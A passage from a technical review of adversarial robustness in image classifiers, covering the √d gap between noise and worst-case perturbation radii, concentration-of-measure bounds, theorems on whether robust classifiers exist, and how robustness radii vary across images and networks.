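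The condition applies separately to the boundary between each pair of classes. Where two of these boundaries meet, the overall decision boundary can have a sharp corner, even for a linear classifier with three classes. Fawzi and colleagues plotted slices of the boundary through the shortest adversarial perturbation and a random direction, and found it nearly flat except at these corners. The curvature they estimated from one slice met their condition for m/d = 1/1,000. They acknowledge that a slice doesn't determine κ, which depends on the sharpest bend in any direction.

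### What Fawzi and colleagues measured

They also measured the ratio directly. For 1,000 images per network, they estimated the length of the shortest perturbation in a random subspace, divided it by the length of the shortest perturbation overall, and divided the result by √(d/m). A value of 1 means the rule is exact. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the images.

| Network | m/d = 1/4 | m/d = 1/16 | m/d = 1/100 | Dimensions at 1/100 |
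|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 8 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | 31 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | 1,505 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 | 1,505 |

The means are all within 10% of the rule. With only eight dimensions, a flat boundary would give 1.11 ± 0.32, so the large spread for MNIST is not evidence of a curved boundary. For VGG-19, a flat boundary would give a spread of about 0.02 instead of the observed 0.08, so some of the variation between photographs must come from the network or from the attack used to find the perturbations.

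The measurements stop at m/d = 1/100, where an adversary still has about 1,500 dimensions to choose from in a photograph. They therefore don't test single random directions, the case that matters for ordinary noise. The same average wouldn't work for single directions, because the mean distance along a random line is infinite even for a flat boundary. A test would have to use a median or the typical radius at a fixed fraction.

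### Other norms and other kinds of noise

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, used the typical radius at a fixed fraction α. They draw noise uniformly from an ℓp ball and find the smallest ball for which a fraction α of the noise vectors change the label. For a linear classifier with weights w, the ratio of this radius to the worst-case radius in the same norm is, up to constants that depend on α,

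d^(1/p) · ‖w‖ (dual norm) / ‖w‖₂

In ℓ2 this ratio is √d for every w. In ℓ∞ it is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which depends on how the weights are spread over the inputs. It is √d when all the weights are equal and falls to 1, where there is no gap, when only one weight is nonzero.

With 3,072 inputs, uniform ℓ∞ noise that causes errors with probability α = 1% has to be 41 times the worst-case radius when the weights are equal, but only 1.02 times when the classifier uses a single input. With a single input, an adversary gains nothing from changing the other 3,071, and the noise can change the one that matters by up to its full size. The ratio for this classifier is still 24 in ℓ2, because most of the ℓ2 noise falls on inputs it ignores. The one-input classifier is an extreme case, since the ℓ∞ factor approaches 0.80√d for randomly chosen weights.

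The result for Gaussian noise covers noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. The factor is again √d if the noise is equally strong in all directions, and 1 if all of it lies along the boundary's normal. Natural disturbances such as blur or shadow change many pixels together, so their effect depends on how closely they align with the normal. For these, the factor need not be √d.

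Franceschi and colleagues extended both results to boundaries that lie between two parallel planes near the input. These boundaries can have sharp corners, as those of ReLU networks do, while Fawzi and colleagues' results require smooth ones. Franceschi and colleagues then tested single noise vectors on VGG-19, using 200 ImageNet photographs and α = 1.5%. They set one constant in their formula using a linear classifier for MNIST digits, and the formula also gave accurate predictions for VGG-19. In ℓ2, the formula puts the typical radius at about 200 times the worst-case radius, which they estimated with an attack. A perfectly flat boundary would give a ratio of 179.

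In another test, Franceschi and colleagues added noise only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 photographs. At α = 15%, the ratio was mostly between √d/2 and 2√d, as predicted, but it exceeded this range for some photographs with many white pixels. They suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so their relation to the boundary is not random. They also predicted how coarsely an image can be stored before its label changes, treating the rounding error as ℓ∞ noise. Most photographs kept their label at only 3 bits, despite obvious distortion.

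### How rarely random noise crosses a flat boundary

A typical radius gives the noise size at which errors reach a chosen rate. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, asked instead how often noise of a given size causes an error. If a flat boundary is at a distance ε from the input and the noise is uniform in an ℓ2 ball of radius δ, the probability of a changed label is at most

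½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2)

The bound comes from comparing volumes. The part of the ball beyond the boundary is a cap whose base has radius √(δ² − ε²), and the cap fits inside half a ball of that radius. When δ = 10ε, the smaller ball has 99.5% of the radius of the larger one. In 3,072 dimensions, the ratio of their volumes is 0.995 to the power 3,072, or about 0.00002%.

Sutton and colleagues then prove that this can be typical of an accurate classifier. They draw two classes from separate balls of radius 1, with the centres slightly apart and a flat boundary halfway between them. In high dimension, nearly all points are on the correct side, most are close enough to the boundary for a small adversarial perturbation to push them across, and random noise of a fixed length almost never changes the predicted label.

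This result depends on the separation between the classes. If the two classes are the two halves of a single ball, most points lie within about 1/√d of the boundary, and noise as long as the ball's radius changes about a quarter of the labels in any high dimension. Sutton and colleagues describe this as the gap disappearing, but the typical radius is still about √d times the worst-case radius. Noise causes errors here because the worst-case radius has shrunk to about 1/√d, which brings the typical radius down to about 1.

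### Experiments with 2,000 noise vectors per image

Sutton and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, GTSRB traffic signs and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They trained a separate convolutional network to distinguish each pair of classes. For each correctly classified image, they computed the gradient of the loss and tried 256 step lengths from 0 to 5 in that direction. They defined the attack radius as the smallest step length that changed the label.

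They drew 2,000 noise vectors from an ℓ2 ball and scaled them to 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the attack radius of each image. In high dimension, almost all such vectors have a length close to the ball's radius. They counted an image as flipped if any of the 2,000 vectors changed its label. They left out images on which the attack had failed, which were about 10% of the test images for CIFAR-10 and almost half for Fashion-MNIST. For ImageNet they used two existing networks, 20,480 photographs and only the largest noise.

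| Test images | Flipped at 2 times the attack radius | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Not measured | Not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | Not measured | Not measured | 1.4% |

The first three rows are medians over pairs of classes numbered consecutively in the dataset. CIFAR-10 has nine such pairs. Over all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the median at 10 times the attack radius is 29%, and individual pairs range from 5% to 59%.

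An image whose label can be changed by an attack still keeps its label under most random noise of the same size. An attack of length 1.94 changed the label of a cat image, but only 83 of 2,000 random noise vectors ten times as long did so. For an aeroplane image, an attack of length 0.39 was enough, but only 4 of 2,000 noise vectors ten times as long changed the label. The experiments confirm that random testing is a very inefficient way to find adversarial examples.

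### Where the flat boundary fails

However, the measurements don't agree with the flat-boundary formula. For a CIFAR-10 image and noise at 10 times the distance to the boundary, the formula gives an error probability of at most one in ten million per noise vector. With 2,000 vectors per image, at most 0.02% of images should flip, or 0.003% using the exact volume of the cap, but about 41% flipped in the experiment. At 5 times the distance, the expected share is below 10⁻²⁰, but 2.6% flipped.

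The disagreement is much smaller when measured as distance. A flat boundary would produce 41% flipped images if the noise were 16 times the distance instead of 10 times. The probability of an error falls so steeply with distance that a factor of 1.6 in distance becomes a factor of thousands in probability. Fawzi and colleagues and Franceschi and colleagues could therefore find good agreement with a flat boundary because they measured distances, while Sutton and colleagues found a large disagreement because they counted rare events.

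One likely reason for the disagreement is that the attack radius is only an upper bound on the worst-case radius. The attack follows a single gradient direction without updating it. If it overestimated every distance by 60%, a flat boundary would give the observed 41%. It did overestimate some distances. Noise no longer than the attack radius flipped up to 0.26% of the test images, depending on the pair of classes, so for those images random sampling found a closer adversarial example than the attack did. The step lengths were also about 0.02 apart, so the attack would record a distance of 0.002 as 0.02.

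The boundary may also curve towards the images. To produce the 41% without any error in the attack, its radius of curvature would have to be about 130 times the distance between the image and the boundary. The curvature need not be the same in every direction, because the effect of random noise depends on the average over all directions. Twenty directions with a radius of curvature equal to that distance would be more than enough, even if the other 3,051 were flat.

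Such a shape is plausible. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of the geometry of adversarial examples, reports that the training loss around an image has high curvature in a few directions and almost none in the rest. A random slice through such a boundary would usually look almost flat, as it did in Fawzi and colleagues' plots. Additional flat pieces of boundary are a less likely explanation, because even a thousand of them, all as close as the nearest, would raise the expected share of flipped images from 0.003% to only about 3%.

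A constant overestimate or a constant bend can't also explain the results at 5 times the attack radius, where both predict almost no flips but 2.6% of images flipped. The ratio must therefore vary between images. For the images that flipped, either the attack radius must be roughly three times the distance to a flat boundary, or the boundary must bend more sharply. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because nobody computed the true worst-case radii. A complete verifier could compute them for small networks.

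For ImageNet, a flat boundary at the attack radius would make the probability of noise changing the prediction less than 10⁻³⁰⁰, but noise still changed the prediction for 1.4% to 2.5% of the photographs. An evaluator can therefore use √d to estimate how much noise a network tolerates on a typical input, but the flat-boundary formula is not a reliable way to estimate how often rare errors occur.

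### Training with noise

If random noise rarely reaches the nearest error, training on noisy images should do little to remove that error. Sutton and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 networks with uniform noise of up to 0.1 or 0.5 added to each pixel value, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. Averaged over the nine neighbouring pairs they report, the mean attack radius on test images was 0.91 without noise, 0.51 with the smaller noise and 0.82 with the larger. The larger noise also lowered test accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the pair.

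These averages leave out images that the network misclassifies or that the attack fails on, and the excluded images differ between networks. The attack's weakness also affects all three figures. They still provide no evidence that training with noise moved the boundary away from the images. This doesn't conflict with the results for randomized smoothing, which gets its robustness from the majority vote.

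### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training moves the decision boundary farther from the data. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), it nearly doubled the average estimated ℓ2 distance to the boundary for an MNIST network. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that it also flattens the loss around each image, and that penalising curvature during ordinary training can give comparable robustness. They caution that curvature alone doesn't make a classifier easy to attack, since an adversary's task depends on the distance to the boundary, not its shape.

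*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) estimated the curvature of the decision boundary using only the labels a network returns. The method starts from an image with a different label and moves step by step along the boundary towards the original image. At each step, it fits a circle to a slice of the boundary, and a smaller circle means higher curvature.

On CIFAR-10, the curvature was 15 to 78 times lower for the flattest adversarially trained network than for a network with ordinary training, depending on the distance from the image. On ImageNet, it was 4 to 22 times lower for one adversarially trained ResNet-50. It was 17 to 33 times lower for a ResNet-50 trained on very noisy images for randomized smoothing, so training on noise can flatten a boundary even without moving it much further away.

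Sun measured the ImageNet boundaries at ℓ2 distances of 30 to 80, far beyond the nearest adversarial example of an ordinary network, so the results may not describe the part of the boundary that determines the worst-case radius. They also measure curvature, not how much larger random noise must be than an adversarial perturbation to cause an error.

If adversarial training makes the nearby boundary both flatter and more distant, the √d rule should become more accurate. Doubling the worst-case radius would then double the typical radius. Testing this would require measuring both radii on the same adversarially trained network, with an attack strong enough that its errors don't hide a change in their ratio.

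## Whether any classifier can close the gap

A neural network's worst-case radius is usually far smaller than its typical radius. Better training might close this gap, or the gap might be unavoidable for any classifier. Some theorems cover every possible classifier but need strong assumptions about the data. Others cover only untrained networks with random weights. Most of the evidence about trained networks comes from measurements.

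### Concentration of measure

In high dimension, a quantity that changes slowly from point to point has almost the same value at nearly all random points. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. For example, for a photograph with 150,528 numbers and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, the length of the noise vector has an average of 38.8 and a standard deviation of only 0.07, because unusually large and unusually small coordinates balance out.

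Moving a noisy copy of the photograph by t changes its distance to the nearest error, meaning the nearest input with a wrong label, by at most t. Under Gaussian noise, any quantity with this property has a standard deviation of at most σ, whatever the dimension. If a classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies, the distance is 0 for those copies, and it varies so little that it must be small for nearly all the others.

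Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, make this exact with the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If the classifier mislabels a fraction p of the noisy copies, with p below one half, the fraction of copies within a distance t of an error is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + t/σ )

This reaches one half at t = −σΦ⁻¹(p), so the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.1 and p = 1%, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error and at least 99% lie within 0.47, although the noise has moved them a distance of about 39 from the photograph.

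| Share of noisy copies with a wrong label | Largest possible median distance to an error, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |
| 10⁻²³ | 1.0 |

The bound holds for any classifier. A flat boundary attains it, and any other set of errors with the same probability is at least as close to the typical noisy copy. The bound requires a nonzero error rate in noise, so a test that finds no errors gives no upper limit on the distance.

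### The original photograph is a different case

The inequality applies to noisy copies, not to the photograph itself. If the boundary is flat, the photograph's distance from it is exactly −σΦ⁻¹(p), but other boundaries can be much further away. For example, a classifier could give the right label everywhere within 38.96 of the photograph and a wrong label everywhere beyond. About 1% of noise vectors are longer than 38.96, so the error rate is again 1%. Half of the noisy copies lie within 0.16 of an error, as the inequality requires, but the photograph's worst-case radius is 38.96.

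Randomized smoothing would certify the same distance, 0.23, if 99% of noisy copies got the correct label. But this certified distance is a lower bound for the smoothed classifier at the clean input. The isoperimetric bound is an upper bound for the base network at a typical noisy input. The two distances are equal because a flat boundary is the extreme case for both bounds.

### Noise errors in trained networks

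Ford and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave more like the flat boundary or the ball. For each test image, they found the σ at which noise causes a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error an attack could find. For most images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, these two quantities were close to the flat-boundary relation.

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed most from the √d rule. Its nearest known errors were further away than the rule would predict from its errors in noise, which is some evidence against the idea that adversarial training makes the rule more accurate. However, a weak or failed attack would produce the same pattern.

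An image's nearest error can also be much closer than its error rate in noise suggests. Ford and colleagues describe a photograph of a panda that an ImageNet network labelled "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08. If the boundary with that label were flat, it would be 0.25 from the photograph. An attack aimed at the same label found an error at a distance of 0.19, and an attack that could choose any wrong label found one at 0.024.

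They then ran attacks from 1,000 noisy copies of each image. For all five networks, the median distance to an error was close to the isoperimetric limit. Increasing that distance much further would therefore require the networks to make far fewer errors on noisy images, which is hard to achieve. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

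An adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception to the link between robustness to noise and adversarial robustness. It resisted small ℓ∞ perturbations, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It seems to have learned to threshold each pixel, which removes small changes but not large ones. A network can therefore have a larger worst-case radius at clean images without making fewer errors in noise.

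### Limits for every classifier

The noise argument starts from one image. The same geometry, applied to the whole data distribution, limits the radii of natural inputs, but only if that distribution also concentrates.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes that lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. It proves that for any classifier that mislabels a fraction p of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error on it is at most about −Φ⁻¹(p)/√d, where d is the dimension. In 500 dimensions, a classifier with a 1% error rate on the inner sphere has an average distance of at most about 0.10, while two random points on that sphere are about 1.41 apart.

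One of the trained networks made no errors on 20 million random test points, yet an attack found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18. At an error rate of one in ten million, the average distance to the nearest error could be at most 0.23. Sixty other networks, with three architectures and five training set sizes, also came close to the limit whenever their error rates were high enough to measure.

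This theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes such limits, which depend on ordinary test errors, from limits that hold even when the test error is zero.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves a limit on the worst-case radius of any classifier, assuming that a smooth function generates each image from d independent Gaussian latent variables. If moving the latent variables by t never moves the image by more than L·t, and no class contains more than half of the images, then at least 83% of images have a worst-case radius of at most 2L. The perturbed image is also one that the function can generate.

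This result is stronger when d, the number of latent variables, is large. If images have the same average length as their lists of latent variables, that length is about √d. With L = 1 and 10,000 latent variables, a perturbation of length 2 is 2% of the image's length. With 20 latent variables it is 45%, which is not small. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi also point out that the theorem applies to human vision, so if people are robust to small perturbations, natural images can't come from a smooth function of many latent variables.

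*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), by Shafahi and colleagues, derives limits for data on a sphere and in the unit cube, where each pixel value lies between 0 and 1. For the cube, the key quantity is U, the highest density a class reaches relative to a uniform distribution over the cube. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) restates the theorem and its condition that U stay bounded as the dimension grows.

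The Gaussian inequality implies that if a classifier assigns a class at most half of the cube, at most 0.6% of the cube's volume is both in that class's region and more than 1 away from the region's boundary. At most 0.6% × U of the class's images can therefore be classified correctly with a worst-case radius above 1. A radius of 1 is small for images the size of CIFAR-10's, since two random points in the cube are about 22.6 apart.

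But U can be enormous. If a class used only half the range of each of 3,072 pixel values, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵. The same calculation would then guarantee adversarial examples only within a distance of about 26, which is more than the distance between most pairs of images. Rescaling the cube would tighten the bound in this example, but real images occupy a much more complicated region.

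Another theorem, from *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026), assumes that the data have positive density throughout the cube. Where the more likely label changes, a classifier that also changes its label leaves nearby inputs vulnerable, while one that keeps the same label makes more errors on unattacked inputs. For the hardest distributions the theorem allows, attacks raise the error rate of even a classifier designed with full knowledge of the distribution. The increase is proportional to the attack radius r or, in rougher cases, to a lower power such as r^0.75. The theorem does not describe how the increase depends on the dimension.

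### Why real data may allow robust classifiers

Real classes may have empty space between them. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and a classifier gives each input the label of the nearest possible image. An image perturbed by less than r is still closer to the original than to any image of another class, so the worst-case radius is at least r at every image. This example is consistent with the theorems because two well-separated classes of equal size don't concentrate as a single Gaussian does.

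The concentric spheres also have a robust classifier, whose boundary is at radius 1.15. It makes no errors on either sphere and gives every point a worst-case radius of 0.15. No accurate classifier has a higher average worst-case radius over the two spheres, because each inner point is only 0.3 from an outer point. Random noise typically needs a length of about 0.57 to move an inner point across the boundary, so the point's typical radius is less than four times its worst-case radius, even in 500 dimensions. Random noise almost always moves an outer point away from the boundary, so its typical radius is infinite. The gap can therefore vary greatly between inputs with the same worst-case radius.

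Finding this boundary from data is harder than writing it down. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, so it can represent the perfect boundary. The network learned that boundary from 50 million training points. With one million, its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰, but 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside the correct range and attacks still found errors.

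*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that succeeds on the spheres. It links two points if the distance between them is below a threshold slightly above √2. In high dimension, this links nearly all inner points to one another and leaves outer points with no links, which distinguishes the classes almost perfectly even under attack.

For real images, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether a low error rate alone could force errors to be close. They used a flat boundary to cut off the 1% of MNIST digits that lie farthest along the direction in which the digits vary most. The average distance from a digit to the region beyond this boundary was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away on average. A theorem that uses only the error rate therefore cannot explain why the network's errors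 are so close.

The direction of the cut matters a lot. A cut along a direction in which the digits hardly vary contained only 0.01% of them, yet the average distance to it was 0.084. A sphere has no such directions because it looks the same from every side, so a theorem about spheres can miss a kind of robustness that is possible with real data.

### Existence of stable networks

In *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, Liu and Hansen (2025) prove that if a robust way of labelling images exists, a neural network can represent it. They define a classifier's class stability as the integral of its worst-case radius over the input domain, which equals the average radius multiplied by the domain's volume.

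Their first theorem states that for any target classifier on a bounded domain and any ε > 0, some network with one hidden layer gives the target's label at every point more than ε from the target's boundary. If the target has a worst-case radius of 5 at a photograph, the network's radius there is at least 5 − ε. Their second theorem gives a network with class stability almost as high as the target's. This network disagrees with the target only on a set of arbitrarily small volume and is correct on any chosen finite list of points away from the boundary.

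Realistic photographs fill almost none of the input space, so a set of small volume may still contain many of them. The second theorem therefore does not guarantee accuracy on new photographs, while the first does for those far enough from the boundary. Neither theorem limits the size of the network or provides a way to find it. Liu and Hansen warn that, for other problems, researchers have proved that accurate networks exist but that no algorithm can compute them beyond a certain accuracy.

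von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, address the size. They average the worst-case radius over the data distribution and call this average S. Suppose n training points have noisy labels, and a classifier fits them better than the best possible error rate on new data. If the inputs concentrate as Gaussian data do, then with high probability S is at most about √(p/(nd)), up to constants and a term that shrinks as 1/√d. Here p is the logarithm of the number of available classifiers, which roughly corresponds to the number of parameters.

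The proof is a counting argument. Under concentration, a single stable classifier is very unlikely to match random label errors on many points, so a collection must contain an enormous number of stable classifiers before one of them is likely to. A classifier with about as many parameters as training points therefore has an S of at most roughly 1/√d, and a stability that doesn't shrink with dimension needs about n·d parameters.

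For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, n·d is about 154 million. Von Berg and colleagues note that if the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, its dimension can replace d. For a 20-dimensional surface, the product falls to one million. The theorem ignores constants, so neither number is a design target, and the condition is necessary but not sufficient. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had higher stability.

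### Networks with random weights

Theorems about random networks fix one input and show that most choices of weights put the decision boundary close to it, so they need no assumption about how images are distributed. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) reports that Daniely and Shacham proved this for fully connected ReLU networks whose layers become narrower, and that later work removed the condition on width.

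Daniely extended the result to convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of an image. The random weights in the first layer have no preferred direction, so rotating the input has the same effect as drawing new weights. If the activation function is odd, like the hyperbolic tangent, reversing the sign of the input also reverses the sign of the output. The network therefore gives each of its two labels to half of the rotated inputs. An isoperimetric inequality for rotations then implies that nearly every rotated input is close to one with the other label. A second theorem covers ReLU networks of fixed depth.

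The distance in these theorems shrinks as the number of values at each position grows. A colour photograph has only three values per position, so the theorems give no useful distance for raw photographs. The theorems also don't show how to find the adversarial example.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, improved the distance and showed that one step along the gradient is enough. They consider a network with a single output whose sign determines the label. A simplified version of their proof, which follows the gradient continuously, has three parts:

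- The output at the input is at most some constant a in size.
- The gradient there has a length of at least some constant C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient's length is therefore at least 2C/3 along the whole path. Following it for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips.

Neither a nor C depends on the number of input values, while the length of a typical input grows as the square root of that number. For 150,528 input values, the perturbation is on the order of 1/388 of the input's length. The theorem holds with probability at least 95% for networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. It also limits how fast the layers can widen and requires the number of values per position to grow with the logarithm of the number of positions, so three colour values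 per pixel may not be enough.

A random network's labels are meaningless, so these results concern label changes rather than mistakes. They show that convolution alone doesn't keep the decision boundary away from the input, but training could still move the boundary. Daniely cites similar theorems for trained networks, but only for those with two layers.

### Exponential misalignment in trained networks

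Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli suggest in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) that trained networks are vulnerable because each class covers far too much of the input space. They sampled the region that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence, or 80% for ImageNet. They started each sample as random noise and adjusted it along the gradient until it reached the confidence threshold.

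They then measured the effective dimension of the samples. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal directions, this dimension is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

It equals 1 when all the variation is along one direction, and it equals the number of inputs when the variation is equal in every direction. CLIP, in the last row of the table, is a model that matches images with text.

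| Network and images | Number of inputs | Effective dimension of natural images in a class | Effective dimension of the network's class region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | About 10 | About 3,060 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | About 10 | About 250 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | About 20 | Over 130,000 |
| CLIP, photographs of scenes | 150,528 | About 20 | Over 135,000 |

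For CLIP, a meaningless string of letters gave about the same dimension as a real description. Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. Across 18 networks, those with lower effective dimension had higher accuracy under attack, and random images were further from those networks' class regions. Most samples looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. Those classes had effective dimensions from 80 to 307.

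Unlike the dimension of the input space, this effective dimension can change with training, so the account suggests a way to make networks more robust. But the sampling method may produce part of the correlation. The starting noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so if a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the samples remain close to noise and keep nearly the full dimension. A high effective dimension and a short distance to the class region could therefore be two measurements of the same weakness, not a cause and its effect.

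Their mathematical model, which treats each class region as a randomly placed ellipsoid, also explains the trend better than it explains the actual distances. It predicts that the distance to a region falls from about 22 to 7 as the region's dimension rises to 3,072, but attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks succeed at much shorter distances, such as 0.16 for one image in Ford and colleagues' experiments. None of the 18 networks was trained to directly lower the effective dimension, so the experiments don't show whether doing so would move the decision boundary away from natural images.

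## How radii vary across inputs and training runs

The worst-case radii of 100 test images can differ by a factor of more than 20 on one network, and training the same network again from a different random start changes them all. Published results usually summarize this spread with one number, such as the mean radius or the share of radii above a threshold. Which of two networks looks more robust can depend on the number used.

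### The robust-accuracy curve

The robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose worst-case radius R is at least ε. If mislabelled inputs have a radius of 0, then for every ε above 0,

A(ε) = (number of inputs with R ≥ ε) / (number of inputs)

The curve of robust accuracy against ε starts at the ordinary accuracy and drops each time ε passes the radius of another input, so it shows all the radii. Robust accuracy at a single ε is one point on it. The certified accuracy curve lies on or below this curve, and the curve of accuracy under attack lies on or above it.

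*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed plotting robustness as a function of ε. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three recent conferences. Twelve gave results for only one ε, and five covered a wide range of values.

Risse and colleagues attacked small CIFAR-10 networks at three values of ε in the ℓ∞ norm. The table gives accuracy under attack for four of the networks. Maximum-margin training adds a loss term that pushes the decision boundary away from the training images.

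| ε | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Certified training | Maximum-margin and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 40% | 62% | 57% | 58% |
| 4/255 | 1% | 32% | 43% | 37% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 8% | 27% | 16% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 but falls well behind certified training at 8/255. Both values are within the range of up to 10/255 that researchers typically use for CIFAR-10. The attack may have missed some adversarial examples, so the true curves could be lower. Risse and colleagues also prove that for any two sets of ε values with no values in common, there are two classifiers and a data distribution such that one classifier is more robust at every ε in the first set and the other is more robust at every ε in the second.

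Using a single ε can also reward a network for moving its boundary just past that distance. Risse and colleagues found that the slope of the curve changes at about 0.1 for two networks trained at ε = 0.1, one on handwritten digits and the other on pictures of clothing. They regard this as a possible sign of overfitting to the threshold.

Changing the norm can also change how classifiers rank. For a linear classifier, the radius is |w·x + b| divided by a norm of w, so changing the norm multiplies every radius by the same factor, which rescales the curve without changing its shape. This factor can differ between two linear classifiers, so their curves may cross in one norm but not in another.

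### The distribution of radii in digit classifiers

Bosman and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in their nearly exact ℓ∞ radii for 12 MNIST networks, measured in steps of 0.002. At ε = 0.012, a network with 669,000 parameters had a robust accuracy of 100% on its training images, compared with 93% for a network with 2.9 million. At ε = 0.04, the smaller network had 49% and the larger one 66%. These percentages exclude misclassified images.

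For 11 of the 12 networks, the radii showed no statistically significant departure from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the radius follows a bell curve. Most radii in such a distribution lie below the mean, and a few are much larger. Bosman and colleagues suggest a link to the gradients of trained networks, which tend to be close to log-normal. Near a flat boundary, the radius is roughly the margin divided by the length of the margin's gradient, so it would be log-normal if the margin and the gradient's length were log-normal and independent.

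The data don't support using a log-normal distribution fitted to 100 measured radii to calculate how many images in a million have a radius below some small value. One of the 11 networks had a mean radius of 0.071 on the training images, with a standard deviation of 0.035. A log-normal distribution with these values would give fewer than one image in a billion a radius below 0.003. But the lowest recorded radius was 0.001 for both the 97 training images and the 98 test images, so in each set the verifier failed to prove at least one image safe at 0.003. Time-outs could explain these failures, but they were rare for these networks and usually occur close to the true radius.

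The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is insensitive to such images because it measures the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves, and one image in 100 moves the observed curve by only one percentage point. When Bosman and colleagues used 400 other training images for each of five networks, the radii no longer passed the test. They attribute this to the test being too strict for large samples of rounded values. A larger sample also makes a real departure from the log-normal distribution easier to detect, so the log-normal curve may be only an approximation that fits the middle of the distribution.

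### Training images and test images

Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the radii of training and test images for any of the 12 networks, and conclude that new images have the same distribution of radii. Test images could have had smaller radii, because training can move the boundary away from the training images.

With about 100 images in each group, however, the comparison could easily miss a small difference. For a typical standard deviation of 0.035, the difference between two means has a standard error of 0.005. The mean radius was lower on the test images for ten networks and the same for the other two, and the largest differences were about 0.007. Ten results in the same direction would be unlikely by chance if they were independent, but all the networks were tested on nearly the same images, which may have been slightly harder. The results rule out a large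 difference between training and test radii, but not one of 5% or 10%.

### Which images are fragile

An image might have a small radius because it is ambiguous, in which case its radius should be small for every network. To check this, Bosman and colleagues ranked the images by radius for each network and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the images are in the same order for both networks, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

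The average correlation between pairs of networks was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. Individual pairs ranged from 0.18 to 0.82 on training images and from 0.13 to 0.72 on test images. Networks with similar architectures tended to have higher correlations. The radius therefore depends partly on the image and partly on the network, and a list of one network's fragile images is a poor guide to another's. Even when two networks are fragile at the same image, the adversarial examples can lead to different wrong labels.

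Radii also vary between classes. Bosman, Münz and colleagues compared the radii of different digits in MNIST classifiers and found significant differences in most cases. Robust accuracy on the whole test set can therefore be much higher than the robust accuracy for one digit and lower than that for another.

### Why the minimum depends on the sample

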